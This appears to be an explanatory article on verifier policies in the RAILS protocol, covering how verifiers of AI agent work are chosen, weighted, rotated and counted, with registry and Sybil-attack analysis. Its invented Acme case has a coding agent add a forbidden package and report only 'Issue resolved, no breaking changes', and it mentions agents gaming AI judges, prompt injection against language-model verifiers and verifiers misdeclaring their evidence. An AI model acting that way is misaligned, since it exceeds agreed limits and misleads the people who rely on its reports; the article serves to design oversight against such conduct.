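# Verifier policies: how independent verifiers of AI agent behaviour are selected, rotated and counted

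## What is a verifier policy, and what problem does it address?

A verifier policy is a set of rules for checking an AI agent's work. It determines which verifiers examine the work, how many take part, when new ones replace them, and how many must agree before the work counts as done. An AI agent here means a program, usually built around a large language model, that acts on somebody's behalf, for example by writing and deploying code, buying goods, booking rooms or moving money. A verifier examines evidence about what the agent did and returns a verdict. Verifiers can be short deterministic programs, AI models or people.

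The term "verifier policy" comes from RAILS (Real-Time Agent Integrity & Ledger Settlement), a June 2026 protocol for deciding whether an agent has done what it agreed to do before a payment becomes final. Juries, financial audits and fault-tolerant computers have long needed rules about who checks, how many check and what counts as agreement, and most of the useful theory comes from those fields.

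### Why one checker is a weak safeguard

RAILS illustrates the problem with an invented job. A company, Acme Corp, hires a coding agent, coder-v2, for 1,500 dollars to fix a fault in its payments service, which charges a customer twice when the same notification arrives twice within five seconds. The contract forbids adding third-party software packages without approval. The agent fixes the fault, writes a test for it and passes the existing tests, but it also adds a third-party package without asking. Its full report is "Issue resolved, no breaking changes."

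Anyone who relied on that report would never learn of the package. Payment systems do little to help with this type of failure. In a second invented case, a shopping agent is authorised to spend up to 60 dollars at approved merchants on a replacement laptop charger. It spends 45 dollars on a 65-watt unit when the user needed 100 watts. The authorisation was valid, the payment went through, and the merchant shipped what the agent ordered. Card-dispute procedures cover faults by the seller, and the seller made none. Somebody has to compare the delivered charger with the original request rather than rely on the agent's statement that they match.

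Appointing a single checker is an unreliable remedy, because the checker can make a mistake, fall for a misleading account or take a bribe. In the Acme case, an AI judge reads the agent's report and passes the work. A human engineer reads the actual code changes, which clearly show the new package, and passes it too. Had Acme relied on either one alone, it would have had no reason to hold back any of the fee. These failures are scripted, but the designers' own tests point the same way. Nine language models each judged work alone, using only an agent's report, and the share of defective work they accepted ranged from none to nearly all. Bribery is harder to detect than error, because a signed verdict that a verifier and an agent's owner agreed on in private looks the same as an honest one.

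When there is only one verifier, the effects of its own circumstances can also look like facts about what it is checking. Krausz (2026), in *The verification.\* Constraint Family*, describes a natural experiment in which one requester recorded 3,008 responses from a web address over nineteen days with the status code that servers send to clients that make requests too often. A once-a-day survey of the same address over the same period recorded none. The first requester had caused the refusals by sending requests too often, but its log alone would have made the service look unreliable.

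Krausz keeps the single verifier but tries to constrain it. His proposal is an individual draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes many of the internet's technical standards. It reached version 03 in October 2026 and has no IETF endorsement. Before an agent acts on a factual claim, a verifier checks the claim and signs a receipt that records one of four states: verified, contradicted, indeterminate or not evaluated. If the verifier's own tools failed, the receipt must carry a separate code, so that a crash is not mistaken for a finding. The party relying on the receipt then applies a fixed, published rulebook to the signed contents to recompute whether the result is act or halt, with any ambiguity resulting in a halt. Receipts may also carry digests of the sources consulted, which lets others repeat the derivation offline.

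This design has no panel, so it has no quorum or rotation to define. Recomputation exposes tampering and misapplied rules, but it does not by itself supply a second opinion. If the verifier misjudges a source and signs the misjudgement, the gate still recomputes correctly. The four-state vocabulary has also had little testing so far. An outside developer reports that his own live verifier passed five public cases in September 2026, but Krausz has not rerun them.

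### RAILS and its makers

RAILS uses several verifiers where the IETF draft uses one. Alex Bogdan and Adrian de Valois-Franklin, of the Toronto company Evolutionairy AI, designed it as a "clearing" layer, a term they take from financial clearing houses. Clearing happens after an agent is authorised to act and before the money moves. It determines whether the agent met its obligation, who is at fault if it did not, and what payment should follow. The pair have described the design in a preprint, a paper posted without waiting for peer review, and have tried a reference implementation on synthetic cases. They have not yet reported results from real agent payments.

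They also have a commercial stake in how people write verifier policies. Their rollout plan starts with the RAILS Score, a verifier meant to run on every output and pick out the jobs that need slower and costlier checks. The next step is RAILS Report Cards, published ratings of AI models that are meant to feed into the protocol's reliability priors. A reliability prior is the weight a verifier's vote carries because of the verifier's past record. An operator who adopted both would send most of its work through the company's verifier and use the company's ratings to help weight votes.

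That verifier has two ingredients. One compares how often words occur in a text with a standard frequency curve. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs*, report that this takes about 2.6 microseconds per token (a word or piece of a word), which is fast enough to run on everything. They also say that it does no better than chance on reasoning errors phrased in the normal vocabulary of a field, and they present it as a first filter to place ahead of other verifiers. The other ingredient is a behavioural profile of the model that produced the work, covering traits such as whether it gives way to a user who is confident and wrong. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) sets out how to measure such traits. Neither ingredient compares a piece of work with the terms of its contract, so in the Acme case other verifiers would have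 to do that.

The designers do not claim that every job needs a panel. Clearing adds little when the buyer can easily test the result, for instance by running tests it already has, and a five-dollar task does not justify six verifiers.

### The policy as part of a signed contract

RAILS starts from an obligation, a signed statement of what the agent must do and how others will judge its work. Formally, the obligation $O$ is a list of twelve elements. The first six are an identifier, the contracting parties, the agents with authority to act, the task, the acceptance criteria and the evidence that the job must produce. The seventh, $P_v$, is the verifier policy. The eighth, $\varphi_O$, is the admissibility floor, the weakest kind of evidence a verdict can rest on and still count. $P_s$ and $P_f$ hold the rules for payment and finality. The last two elements are the parties' signatures and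 a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text.

$P_v$ has four jobs:

- It selects verifiers from a verifier registry, the list of those eligible.
- It fixes the composition of the verification mesh, which is the panel that checks this one obligation.
- It sets the rules for rotation, the planned replacement of verifiers from one obligation to the next.
- It sets the quorum, meaning the number or weight of verdicts required before the aggregator may decide. The aggregator is the function that combines the verifiers' verdicts into one decision.

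The verifier policy is part of the signed obligation, so neither party can switch to more favourable verifiers after seeing the work. This also means that a badly chosen panel stays in force unless the parties sign a new obligation.

RAILS formally guarantees that no payment instruction goes out on evidence below the floor, and its designers describe the proof as immediate from the definitions. The guarantee does not cover whether the verdict is correct. An honest verifier can read excellent evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion, as the engineer at Acme did. Protection against that kind of error has to come from which verifiers are chosen, how many there are and how independent they are of one another, and in RAILS those choices belong in $P_v$.

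### From signing to a final decision

Once the parties have found each other and negotiated terms, an obligation passes through eight stages.

1. **Binding.** The parties sign. From then on the obligation is fixed.
2. **Pre-clearance.** The system computes the exposure, a score for how much could be lost if it wrongly accepts the work. Exposure governs which verifiers will run, how long the payment stays reversible and how much collateral the agent's side must post (500 dollars in the Acme case). The mesh now has its members but is not yet running.
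3. **Execution.** The agent does the job.
4. **Evidence submission.** The agent's side and any third parties assemble a signed envelope of evidence and label each item by class. Verifiers work from this envelope and have no direct view of what the agent did.
5. **Verification.** Each verifier examines the envelope independently of the others.
6. **Adjudication.** The aggregator drops any verdict that relied on evidence below the floor and combines the rest. It issues separate findings on performance (did the agent complete the task?) and on policy (did it stay within the rules?).
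7. **Settlement instruction.** The payment system receives its orders, which remain provisional and reversible.
8. **Finality.** The decision becomes final when four conditions hold together: the evidence meets the floor, the panel's confidence exceeds a set minimum, no serious conflict among the verifiers remains open, and the time for appeal has run out.

If the mesh cannot reach the required confidence, the case goes to a human arbiter, whose verdict counts as one more vote under the same evidence rules. An appeal sends the case back to the verifiers with any new evidence. Some cases close as "unverifiable" without a decision.

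The first two stages fit together awkwardly because the policy is fixed at signing, but the system matches it to the registry only afterwards. The system then calculates the verifiers and the quorum from the exposure score, $P_v$ and the operator's own settings. $P_v$ probably states rules or limits, and the operator names the verifiers later. It is unclear how much freedom the operator has in naming them, which matters because a party that does this after the contract binds has real power over the outcome.

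### What a verifier returns

Every verifier has the same form, whether it is a ten-line script or a person. It takes the obligation $O$ and the evidence envelope $E$ and returns five things:

$$v_i : (O, E) \rightarrow (s_i, c_i, B_i, \ell_i, r_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is the verdict, at minimum one of pass, fail, abstain or disputed, and $c_i$ is the verifier's confidence in it, between 0 and 1. $B_i$ is the evidence the verifier says it relied on. $\ell_i$ is the estimated loss, which applies only when the verdict implies harm. $r_i$ is a role label, such as "constraint" for a checker of fixed rules or "human" for an arbiter. The list omits the reliability prior because the aggregator gets it separately, from the verifier's record.

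Many checking systems require only a verdict or a score. RAILS is unusual in also requiring the evidence basis for each verdict. It sorts evidence into six classes and uses them to disqualify verdicts based on weak evidence.

| Class | What stands behind the item | Example |
|---|---|---|
| SELF | The agent's unverified word | "Issue resolved, no breaking changes" |
| SIGN | The agent's cryptographic signature, which shows who made a claim but not that it is true | Code changes under the agent's own key |
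| WIT | The signature of a third party who witnessed the action | A reviewer's signed approval |
| REC | A signed receipt from an outside system with no interest in the result | A receipt from a hosted software-build service |
| ATT | An attestation from a trusted execution environment (hardware that vouches for the software running inside it) or a similarly hardened machine | A test log from such a machine |
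| PROOF | A cryptographic proof that a computation was correct | A zero-knowledge proof, which confirms a result without revealing the data |

The classes rise in strength from SELF to PROOF, except that neither WIT nor REC outranks the other. A witness (WIT) vouches for having observed an event, while a receipt (REC) records that an outside system processed something. Ranking them would mislead because they can establish different facts, as in the charger purchase. There, the credential issued through the card network counts as a witness statement and is used to check whether the user had authorised the agent. An independent product record counts as a receipt and is used to check whether the unit supplied 100 watts. The obligation therefore sets one floor for authority (WIT) and another for performance (REC).

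These classes grade an item by where it came from, not by whether it is conclusive. For example, a genuine test log can accompany a job that the agent never finished.

A verdict takes the class of the weakest evidence it relies on. At Acme, a vote to release the fee counts only if its evidence is at least class ATT. The AI judge relied on the code changes, which were class ATT, but also on the agent's report, which was class SELF, so its vote was classed as SELF and did not count. Similarly, an attested log that reaches the envelope through the agent's unverified retelling takes the class of the retelling. The rule depends on verifiers honestly declaring what they relied on. If the judge had left the agent's report off its list, its vote would have counted, and the designers treat such misreporting as a separate category of attack.

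The rule can penalise a verifier for using more evidence, because witness statements and receipts are not ranked against each other. If a verifier relies on one of each, its basis falls to SIGN, the strongest class below both. When the floor is WIT, a verifier that relied on the witness statement alone keeps its vote, but one that also relied on an independent receipt loses it. Whoever runs the verifier therefore has a reason to consult less evidence, or to declare less than it consulted.

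### The policy in the worked example

The designers write out the Acme obligation in full, as a data structure that a programmer could build on. Its verifier policy has only two fields, a list of six named verifiers and a count set to 6.

| Name in the policy | What it checks | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| `v_scope` | Whether the agent stayed within the permitted files | Pass |
| `v_dependency` | Whether it added any unapproved packages | Fail |
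| `v_ci_receipt` | Whether the automated tests passed | Pass |
| `v_semantic_llm` (the AI judge) | Whether the work as a whole fulfils the task | Pass |
| `v_policy_authority` | Whether the agent acted within its authority | Pass |
| `v_human_reviewer` | Whether a human engineer approves | Pass |

The aggregator discards the AI judge's pass because it has a weak basis, and the resulting verdict is that the agent completed the task but broke the rules. Acme releases $1,300 of the fee and keeps $200 to cover removing the package. The collateral stays on hold until the 24-hour appeal window closes.

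The outcome is sensible, but it does not follow from the policy. Four of the five surviving verdicts were passes, yet the single fail decided whether a rule had been broken. That requires a rule that assigns verifiers to questions or lets one fail override several passes, and the policy object contains neither. It also has no field for a quorum or rotation. It lists six specific verifiers but has no record of who chose them from the registry, or how.

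The designers call these data structures illustrative and leave the binding format for later work. The formal part of the specification lists rotation and quorum as things a policy sets, but gives no formula or default value for either. The omission matters most for rotation, because the designers count rotation among their three defences against verifiers that lie about their evidence. They also list who registers verifiers as an open governance question.

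Anyone who wants to run a mesh must therefore supply the missing rules on which kinds of verifier to include and how many, who admits and picks them, how to count their votes, how to tell whether they are independent, and how often to replace them.

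## Which kinds of verifier should a mesh contain, and how many?

RAILS describes five verifier roles that are expected to recur across deployments. It requires none of them, and operators can add others.

| Role | What it checks | Evidence it usually rests on | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint | Fixed rules, such as permitted files, banned packages or a required format | Signed artefacts, ATT or higher | It misses violations that nobody wrote a rule for |
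| Receipt | Records from outside systems such as test services, security scanners and ledgers | REC or ATT | It accepts a forged or outdated receipt |
| Semantic | Whether the work as a whole does what the customer wanted, usually judged by a language model | A mixture, often including the agent's own report (SELF) | Bias, or manipulation by the material it reads |
| Policy | Authority, content rules and jurisdiction | A signed mandate, WIT or ATT | The policy has gaps, or changes after the work is done |
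| Human | Disputed or appealed cases | Whatever the operator shows the person | Cost, delay and inconsistency |

A constraint verifier always gives the same answer for the same evidence, so its weakness lies in its rules. At Acme, a script that compares package lists catches the unapproved package, but would miss it if the agent had pasted the package's source code into a permitted file. A receipt verifier can be wrong even when the receipt is genuine, for instance when a passing test log belongs to an earlier version of the code. Semantic verifiers make judgements that no script can express, but language models tend to favour longer answers, answers in a particular position and text that resembles their own. They may also follow instructions hidden in the evidence, an attack known as prompt injection.

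The role names sort verifiers in several different ways. "Policy" refers to the question being checked, "receipt" to a kind of evidence, and "human" to who does the checking. A policy verifier could be a script, a language model or a lawyer, and each would make different mistakes, so an operator who asks for "one policy verifier" has not yet decided how the check will work.

The admissibility floor also determines which roles can vote. Under Acme's floor of ATT, a verifier loses its vote if it relies on a receipt from an ordinary hosted service (REC) or a mandate signed by a third party (WIT). Acme's receipt and policy verifiers keep their votes only because a hardened machine attested the test logs and code changes. If a buyer copied Acme's policy without such a machine, none of its six verifiers' verdicts would count. The parties therefore need to choose the roles and the floor together.

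### Coverage and redundancy

A panel has coverage when its verifiers check different things, and redundancy when several verifiers check the same thing. The Acme panel has plenty of coverage but no redundancy for unapproved packages, which only `v_dependency` is assigned to look for.

If `v_dependency` had used an outdated list of approved packages and returned a pass, Acme would have released the full fee, because the other five verifiers all passed the work. The AI judge and the human engineer both saw the code changes and could have caught the package, but neither was assigned to check for it and both missed it. Because each of the six verifiers had a different job, the mesh had no planned redundancy on any one question.

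An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose each verifier misses 10% of the defects it is responsible for. With one verifier on packages, 10% of package violations get through, however many others are checking something else. With three verifiers on packages, whose errors are independent and whose majority decides, a violation gets through only if at least two miss it:

$$3(0.1)^2(0.9) + (0.1)^3 = 0.028$$

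The miss rate falls from 10% to 2.8%. Real verifiers often share errors, which makes the gain smaller.

Coverage without redundancy also raises the number of false refusals. Suppose a panel has one verifier for each of six questions, each verifier wrongly fails 5% of good work, and any single fail blocks payment. If the errors are independent, the panel refuses $1 - 0.95^6$, or about 26%, of good jobs. Taking the majority of three verifiers on each question would cut this to about 4%, but would require eighteen verifiers.

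Few buyers would pay for eighteen verifiers, so it makes sense to add redundancy where the existing verifier is least reliable or a mistake would do the most harm. Running the same script twice only protects against a crash. A second package check should use a different method, such as inspecting the finished software for the packages it contains. Semantic judgements are a better candidate for extra verifiers because language models differ widely in what they accept.

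The distinction also matters for voting. By default, RAILS takes a weighted majority of the surviving verdicts, which suits several verifiers answering the same question. If the verifiers were specialists checking different things, the file-location checker could help outvote the package checker about a package that the file-location checker never looked for.

### How exposure sets the panel

RAILS calculates the exposure score, $X(O)$, from six inputs:

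- **Authority risk:** how much the agent may do. Permission to sign payments carries more risk than permission to read files.
- **Value at risk:** the fee, the maximum claim and the collateral.
- **Intent ambiguity:** how far the task and its acceptance criteria depend on judgement.
- **Irreversibility:** how hard it would be to undo the agent's actions.
- **Agent history:** past disputes and past problems with the agent's evidence.
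- **Domain sensitivity:** whether the work falls in a field such as medicine, law or finance.

The score must never fall when one of these risks rises. Operators choose the formula, and the reference version is a weighted sum. If each input $x_j$ runs from 0 to 1 and the weights $w_j$ add up to 1, then

$$X(O) = \sum_{j=1}^{6} w_j x_j$$

A weighted sum can hide one serious risk behind several small ones. With equal weights, a completely irreversible job that scores 0.1 on everything else gets an exposure of 0.25. If the lowest band ended at 0.3, this job would get the lightest check. To prevent this, an operator could bar irreversible jobs from the lowest band, or replace the sum with the largest input, which also meets the designers' requirement.

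The inputs are also circular, because collateral counts towards value at risk and the exposure score is supposed to determine how much collateral the agent's side posts. An operator could break the loop by leaving collateral out of the score or by using the amount the parties negotiated beforehand.

The score then feeds into the rule that sets the level of checking:

$$K = g(X, P_v, D)$$

$P_v$ is the verifier policy in the contract. $D$ is the operator's configuration, which includes three thresholds ($x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$) and the default settings for each band. The result, $K$, specifies the verifiers, quorum, settlement timing and collateral.

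| Band | Score | Verifiers | Settlement | Collateral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOW | $X < x_1$ | One deterministic verifier | Instant | None |
| MODERATE | $x_1 \le X < x_2$ | One deterministic and one semantic verifier | Short appeal window | Small |
| ELEVATED | $x_2 \le X < x_3$ | A mesh of several verifiers | Delayed, with funds in escrow | Moderate |
| CRITICAL | $X \ge x_3$ | A mesh and a human arbiter | Extended delay before finality | Full |

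The designers do not say how many verifiers an ELEVATED mesh needs or which roles it should include. None of the bands requires two verifiers to check the same question, so moving up a band can add coverage without adding redundancy. By contrast, the default policy of *rung ai*, a small open-source tool for checking the work of coding agents, requires more independent checking the more serious a possible error would be.

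The MODERATE band is also fragile because it has only two verifiers. If they disagree and carry equal weight, neither side has a majority, and the case may need a human arbiter, which the band was meant to avoid. If the semantic verifier relied on the agent's own report, any floor above SELF removes its vote and leaves only one verifier.

### Why the bands move in steps

The designers chose to vary the number of verifiers in steps rather than along a smooth curve because an operator can only run a whole number of them. Settlement timing likewise comes from a limited set of templates, and parties negotiate collateral in tiers.

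The disadvantage is that a tiny difference in score can completely change how a job is treated. A job just below $x_2$ gets two verifiers and a short appeal window, while a job just above it gets a full mesh and its payment goes into escrow. This gives the agent's side a reason to split one large contract into several smaller ones with lower scores. None of the six inputs adds up related contracts, so the operator would need a separate rule to catch this.

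Cost and response time explain why most jobs are meant to stay in the lower bands. Verifiers can work at the same time, so a mesh that waits for every verdict takes as long as its slowest member. Its cost is the sum of all their costs:

$$T = \max_i t_i, \qquad C = \sum_i c_i$$

Adding an engineer to a panel of scripts can lengthen a check from a fraction of a second to hours. If the panel is already waiting for an engineer, adding a script costs very little and causes no further delay.

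The designers expect most agent transactions to have low exposure and to need a decision in about the time one language model call takes. They reject a semantic judge as the routine check because its model call is expensive and agents can learn to game the judge. A verifier that depends on an attested receipt has to wait for an outside machine, and a person takes minutes or hours. All three belong in the higher exposure bands.

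Operators are meant to use the RAILS Score as a first filter for routine work. However, the exposure rule determines the panel before the agent starts, and the score can only be calculated from a finished output. After that point, the only routes for escalation are the human arbiter and an appeal. The lifecycle has no step for adding a semantic verifier when a LOW job looks suspicious. Operators who want that option will have to write the rule themselves and withhold payment while the extra verifier runs.

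### Acme's panel is larger than its band prescribes

The designers use the Acme job as an example of the MODERATE band. The 24-hour appeal window fits that band, and the collateral of $500 on a $1,500 fee is arguably small. The panel does not fit, because the MODERATE band requires one deterministic verifier and one semantic verifier, but Acme uses two constraint verifiers, a receipt verifier, a semantic judge, a policy verifier and a human engineer. That looks more like a CRITICAL panel. The designers say the engineer is there for escalation, yet the engineer votes in the first round with everyone else.

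The specification does not state whether the band sets a minimum or whether a contract could also reduce the panel. The band may be a minimum that the contract can add to, since the rule for $K$ takes the verifier policy into account and Acme's acceptance criteria separately require approval from one of its engineers.

Following the band literally could have changed the result. The AI judge would still have lost its vote for relying on the agent's report, leaving one deterministic verifier, and the band does not specify which one to choose. With `v_dependency`, Acme would have learned about the package but had no valid verdict on whether the agent fixed the fault. With `v_scope`, the only remaining verdict would have been a pass, and Acme would have paid in full.

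The number of verifiers also depends on how the checks are grouped. A programmer could combine the file check and the package check in one script and count one verifier, or split them and count two, but the work would get the same scrutiny. A policy would be clearer if it listed the questions that need answers and the minimum number of independent verifiers for each.

### Small jobs in large numbers

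The designers' concession that a five-dollar job cannot justify six verifiers fits a general rule. Another verifier is worth its cost when

$$p \times L \times d > c$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the work is defective, and $L$ is the loss from accepting defective work. The new verifier would stop a share $d$ of defects that the existing panel would let through, and $c$ is the cost of running that verifier, including the cost of any good work it wrongly refuses. If $L$ is five dollars and one job in twenty is defective, even a perfect check is worth at most 25 cents. That could pay for a script and perhaps a short call to a language model, but not for an engineer's time.

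A million jobs like this would still lose 250,000 dollars in total if nobody caught the defects. The failures may also happen together, because many copies of the same agent can repeat the same mistake. The exposure score covers one obligation at a time, so all million jobs could fall into the LOW band. The agent's history would raise its score only after somebody discovered the failures, and a single check followed by instant settlement gives people little chance to discover them.

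Random sampling is a cheaper way to find such failures. Sending 1,000 of the million jobs to a fuller panel at 20 dollars each would cost 20,000 dollars, or two cents per job across the million. If the true defect rate is 5% and the panel is accurate, the sample will usually estimate it to within about 1.4 percentage points. Sampling would not recover losses on the other jobs, but it would show the operator that an agent needs closer checking. The designers already propose sampling finished jobs for the narrower purpose of finding verifiers that misreport their evidence.

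How much money goes through with only light checks depends on the mix of jobs. One simulation used job values spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 100,000 dollars, so jobs below 100 dollars made up about 40% of all jobs but only 0.1% of the money. These shares would be very different in a market of mostly five-dollar tasks.

### Why verdicts should keep their labels

Light checking also affects what an agent's track record means. In the worked example, the Acme job adds one to coder-v2's count of cleared obligations, even though the agent broke a rule, which the record counts separately. A five-dollar job that passed a single script would presumably add one as well. The record links to the full decision, so a careful reader could find out how each job passed, but the total doesn't show the difference. A good history lowers exposure, so an agent might earn lighter checks on expensive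 work by completing many cheap, lightly checked jobs.

*ERC-8354* (Fatonie, Firdani and Muhammad, 2026), a draft standard for the programmable blockchain Ethereum, includes a tag that would help. The draft proposes a check before an agent acts, in which an operator supplies a zero-knowledge proof that the agent's proposed action passed the operator's secret rules. The program that accepts the proof should then record the result in a registry that other kinds of verifier also use. Each record has a `mechanism` tag that states how the verifier reached its verdict. The draft names four mechanisms: the agent's own attestation, an independent mediator, a proof against a secret policy, and a check that anyone can repeat from public information.

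A comment in the contract file from Ethereum Improvement Proposals warns that without the tag, these different guarantees could merge into "a single green checkmark". Fatonie and colleagues added the tag at the suggestion of a reviewer who publishes signed verdicts and reported learning the same lesson from experience. The reviewer wanted people to be able to tell a zero-knowledge check from the opinion of a human or a language model. In the forum discussion of *ERC-8004*, the proposed standard that defines the registry, a contributor similarly suggested labelling entries by the type of evidence behind them, such as attested hardware or a reproducible software build.

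These labels matter because even a very strong proof may establish only a narrow claim. An ERC-8354 proof shows that a particular set of rules allowed an action. The proof would be just as valid if the rules allowed everything, and the draft forbids implementers to treat it as evidence that the rules are safe. In RAILS, such a proof would probably belong to the highest evidence class and satisfy any floor, although it would not show whether the agent had completed its job. The tag has seen little use so far. In early August 2026, the working implementation could check only whether an action was on an approved list, and nobody had audited it.

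RAILS already attaches a role label to every verdict and keeps it with the decision. Its default aggregator ignores the label, and a role such as "policy" doesn't show whether a script, a model or a person did the checking. Operators could add the checking method to the label and copy it into the agent's track record. They could then count jobs that passed one script separately from jobs that passed a full mesh, and weight the two differently when calculating exposure.

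## Who gets into the registry, and who picks from it?

A policy that calls for three independent package checkers needs a registry that lists suitable verifiers, but de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (2026) do not supply one in *RAILS*. Who registers verifiers is still an open question, and they expect the answer to differ between software delivery, agent payments and regulated finance.

A registry needs safeguards on both admission and selection. Even a fair draw will usually pick the same operator if that operator owns most of the entries, and careful vetting does little if the agent's side can then pick the most lenient verifier on the list.

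### Identity, keys and competence

Every verifier in RAILS signs its verdicts with its own cryptographic key. A valid signature shows which registered verifier returned a verdict, but not whether two verifiers have different owners or whether either is any good. Whoever runs the registry has to establish those things before letting a verifier in.

*Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) describes a way to trace which company's agent released a given output. The method works only if someone controls which companies can register a key. If companies could enrol themselves, an attacker's entry would look the same as a legitimate one, and every signature would still verify. A registry of verifiers would have the same problem if verifiers could enrol themselves.

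The registry must also be able to cancel a stolen key. In Liu and Yu's prototype, each user keeps a private list of accepted keys and can remove one, but the prototype has no way to notify other users. A mesh built like this could accept a verdict signed with a key that another operator cancelled the day before. A verifier policy should therefore name the list of cancelled keys that applies and state whether a key must be valid only when the verifier signs or also when the decision becomes final.

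*Agent Name Service (ANS)* (Huang, Narajala and colleagues, 2025) describes a fuller admission process, which was designed for agents in general but would suit verifiers too. A registration authority checks the applicant's legal identity before a certificate authority issues a certificate. The registration expires unless the owner renews it, and the authority can revoke it earlier. The registry can also test a claimed skill. For example, if an agent claims to recognise the sentiment of a text, the registry sends it a text with a known answer. The registry can repeat such tests at intervals or after the agent's code changes.

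A single test like this reveals very little about a verifier. The test cases must include defective work, because a verifier that passes everything will be right about every good job. It takes 29 defects caught without a miss to conclude, with 95% confidence, that a verifier misses fewer than one in ten, because one that misses 10% still has a 4.7% chance ($0.9^{29}$) of catching all 29. The registry needs fresh cases each time, since an owner who has seen the old ones can store the answers. A good result is evidence only of skill, and the same verifier might still take a bribe.

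### One operator, many verifiers

Competence tests do not stop an operator from registering one good program under fifty names, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. The operator gets fifty chances to be selected, and counting names makes the resulting panel look independent even if several of its members are the same program.

*ERC-8004*, a draft Ethereum standard with open registration, defines an identity registry for agents, a reputation registry for feedback about them and a validation registry for independent checks of their work. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected the identity and reputation records on three blockchains from the launch in January 2026 to 13 May.

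| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and at least one live service address | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents that the top 1% of wallets own | 58.5% | 12.1% | 54.9% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid feedback once flagged reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

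Most entries were placeholders. On Ethereum, 446 bulk transactions created almost half of the agents, and the largest created 182. Manipulating a reputation cost a median of 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two chains.

According to *AgentValve* (2026), a design for limiting what AI buyers can lose to fake identities, the figures for coordinated reviewers come from an analysis of which wallets got their first money from the same source, and they show possible rather than proven campaigns. A platform that funds wallets for its customers could leave a similar trace. The data also describe agents and reviewers rather than verifiers, because Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment of the validation registry on the three main networks. Still, an open verifier registry would be just as cheap to enter, and controlling a panel that releases payments is worth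 more than a good review.

Checking legal identities makes each extra entry harder to obtain and lets a registry limit each owner to one seat per panel. *AgentValve* describes another limit, based on how much trust participants extend to one another. Fake identities can vouch for each other, but this does not increase the trust that honest participants extend to the group. The design applies this limit to payments, and a verifier registry could use it to cap a group's combined votes according to how much trust it receives from outside the group.

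### Why a starting weight of 0.5 rewards a fresh start

For a first implementation, De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan recommend reliability priors that run from 0 to 1. A newly registered verifier starts at 0.5, and the system updates the figure after each decision. Operators can choose a different scheme. Starting at 0.5 gives honest newcomers a real vote from the first day, but it also makes a new identity more valuable than one with a bad record.

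Suppose the update uses the simplest Bayesian rule that starts from 0.5. A verifier that has been right $r$ times out of $n$ then has the weight

$$W = \frac{r + 1}{n + 2}$$

A verifier that was right in 8 of its first 20 cases has a weight of 9/22, or about 0.41. If its owner registers it again under a new name, the weight goes back up to 0.5. Enough newcomers can also outvote established verifiers. Six newcomers have a combined weight of 3.0, while three established verifiers at 0.9 each have 2.7, so the newcomers would win if all nine were on the same panel.

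The planned RAILS Report Cards could make this worse, because a verifier would start with a prior influenced by the rating of its underlying model. Fifty copies of a well-rated model might then all start with priors above 0.5, even though they are one program with one owner.

A registry could instead start newcomers at zero and have them judge real cases without a vote until they have a record. Honest newcomers would then work without influence, and perhaps without pay, which could discourage them from joining. If the registry knows who owns each verifier, it could attach the record to the owner, so that a new name inherits the old weight and several names share one vote. A deposit that the owner loses for misconduct would also make it more expensive to start again under a new name.

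### ERC-8004 records a verdict but not how to reach one

The validation registry in *ERC-8004* is a public log of requests and answers. In the August 2025 draft, a request names a validator (the standard's term for a verifier) and the agent whose work needs checking, and includes a fingerprint of the data. The validator answers with a number from 0 to 100. The validator can be a single trusted agent, a committee in which a set number of members must agree, or a program that checks a proof. A later version also mentions "trusted judges". The standard fixes the format of the answer and leaves incentives and penalties to the protocol that uses it.

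A score of 100 from a committee of nine has the same form as a score of 100 from a second account that the agent's owner controls. The 2025 draft lets participants combine the roles of agent, client and validator without restriction. According to the trade outlet CryptoSlate, the agent's owner submits the validation request together with the validator's address. Buyers can ignore validators they do not trust, but each buyer has to find out which ones those are.

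De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan see the validation registry as a place to publish RAILS decisions, with RAILS supplying the method that the standard lacks. RAILS adds rules about evidence but, like the standard, has none for choosing the verifier.

### Four ways to choose

| Who or what chooses | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's side | It knows the work and can arrange the check early | It picks a lenient verifier |
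| The client | It bears the loss if defective work gets through | It picks a harsh verifier to avoid paying |
| A reputation score | Work goes to verifiers with good records | Operators fake the records, and newcomers get no work |
| A random draw | Neither party can steer the result | The draw is only as good as the registry |

A client can gain from a false refusal, because it may keep the fee and still have usable work. Letting the client choose the verifiers may therefore reduce leniency but lead to more false refusals. In RAILS both parties sign the obligation, so each can reject a panel it dislikes. This is fairer when they have equal bargaining power. When a large marketplace offers a small buyer a standard contract, the marketplace has in effect chosen the panel.

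In RAILS, a verifier's reputation can influence whether the system selects it and also sets the weight of its vote, so a good or faked record counts twice. *AgentValve* warns about buyers who turn a reputation score directly into a payment decision. The score doesn't limit the loss, so an agent with a good score could receive a payment of any size. Similarly, a verifier that built its record on five-dollar jobs could end up judging a $50,000 contract.

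If a registry lists different kinds of verifiers, five drawn at random might all be file-location checkers. Each question therefore needs its own draw from the verifiers qualified to answer it.

### Verifier shopping

Verifier shopping means trying verifiers until one gives the desired answer, or going straight to one with a reputation for leniency. It does not require a bribe. If the agent's side chooses the verifier, business shifts from strict verifiers to lenient ones, even if all of them believe they are being fair.

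The policy analyst Keller Scholl uses this argument against proposals to license private AI auditors in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. Under these proposals, a government sets safety outcomes and licenses several auditing organisations, and an AI developer that volunteers for certification by one of them gains partial protection from liability. Scholl compares this with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which also had government certification. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and a bank that did not get the top rating could go to a more compliant agency. Any penalty for lax ratings was years away and never large enough to threaten the agencies' survival, whereas strict ratings would have lost them customers immediately.

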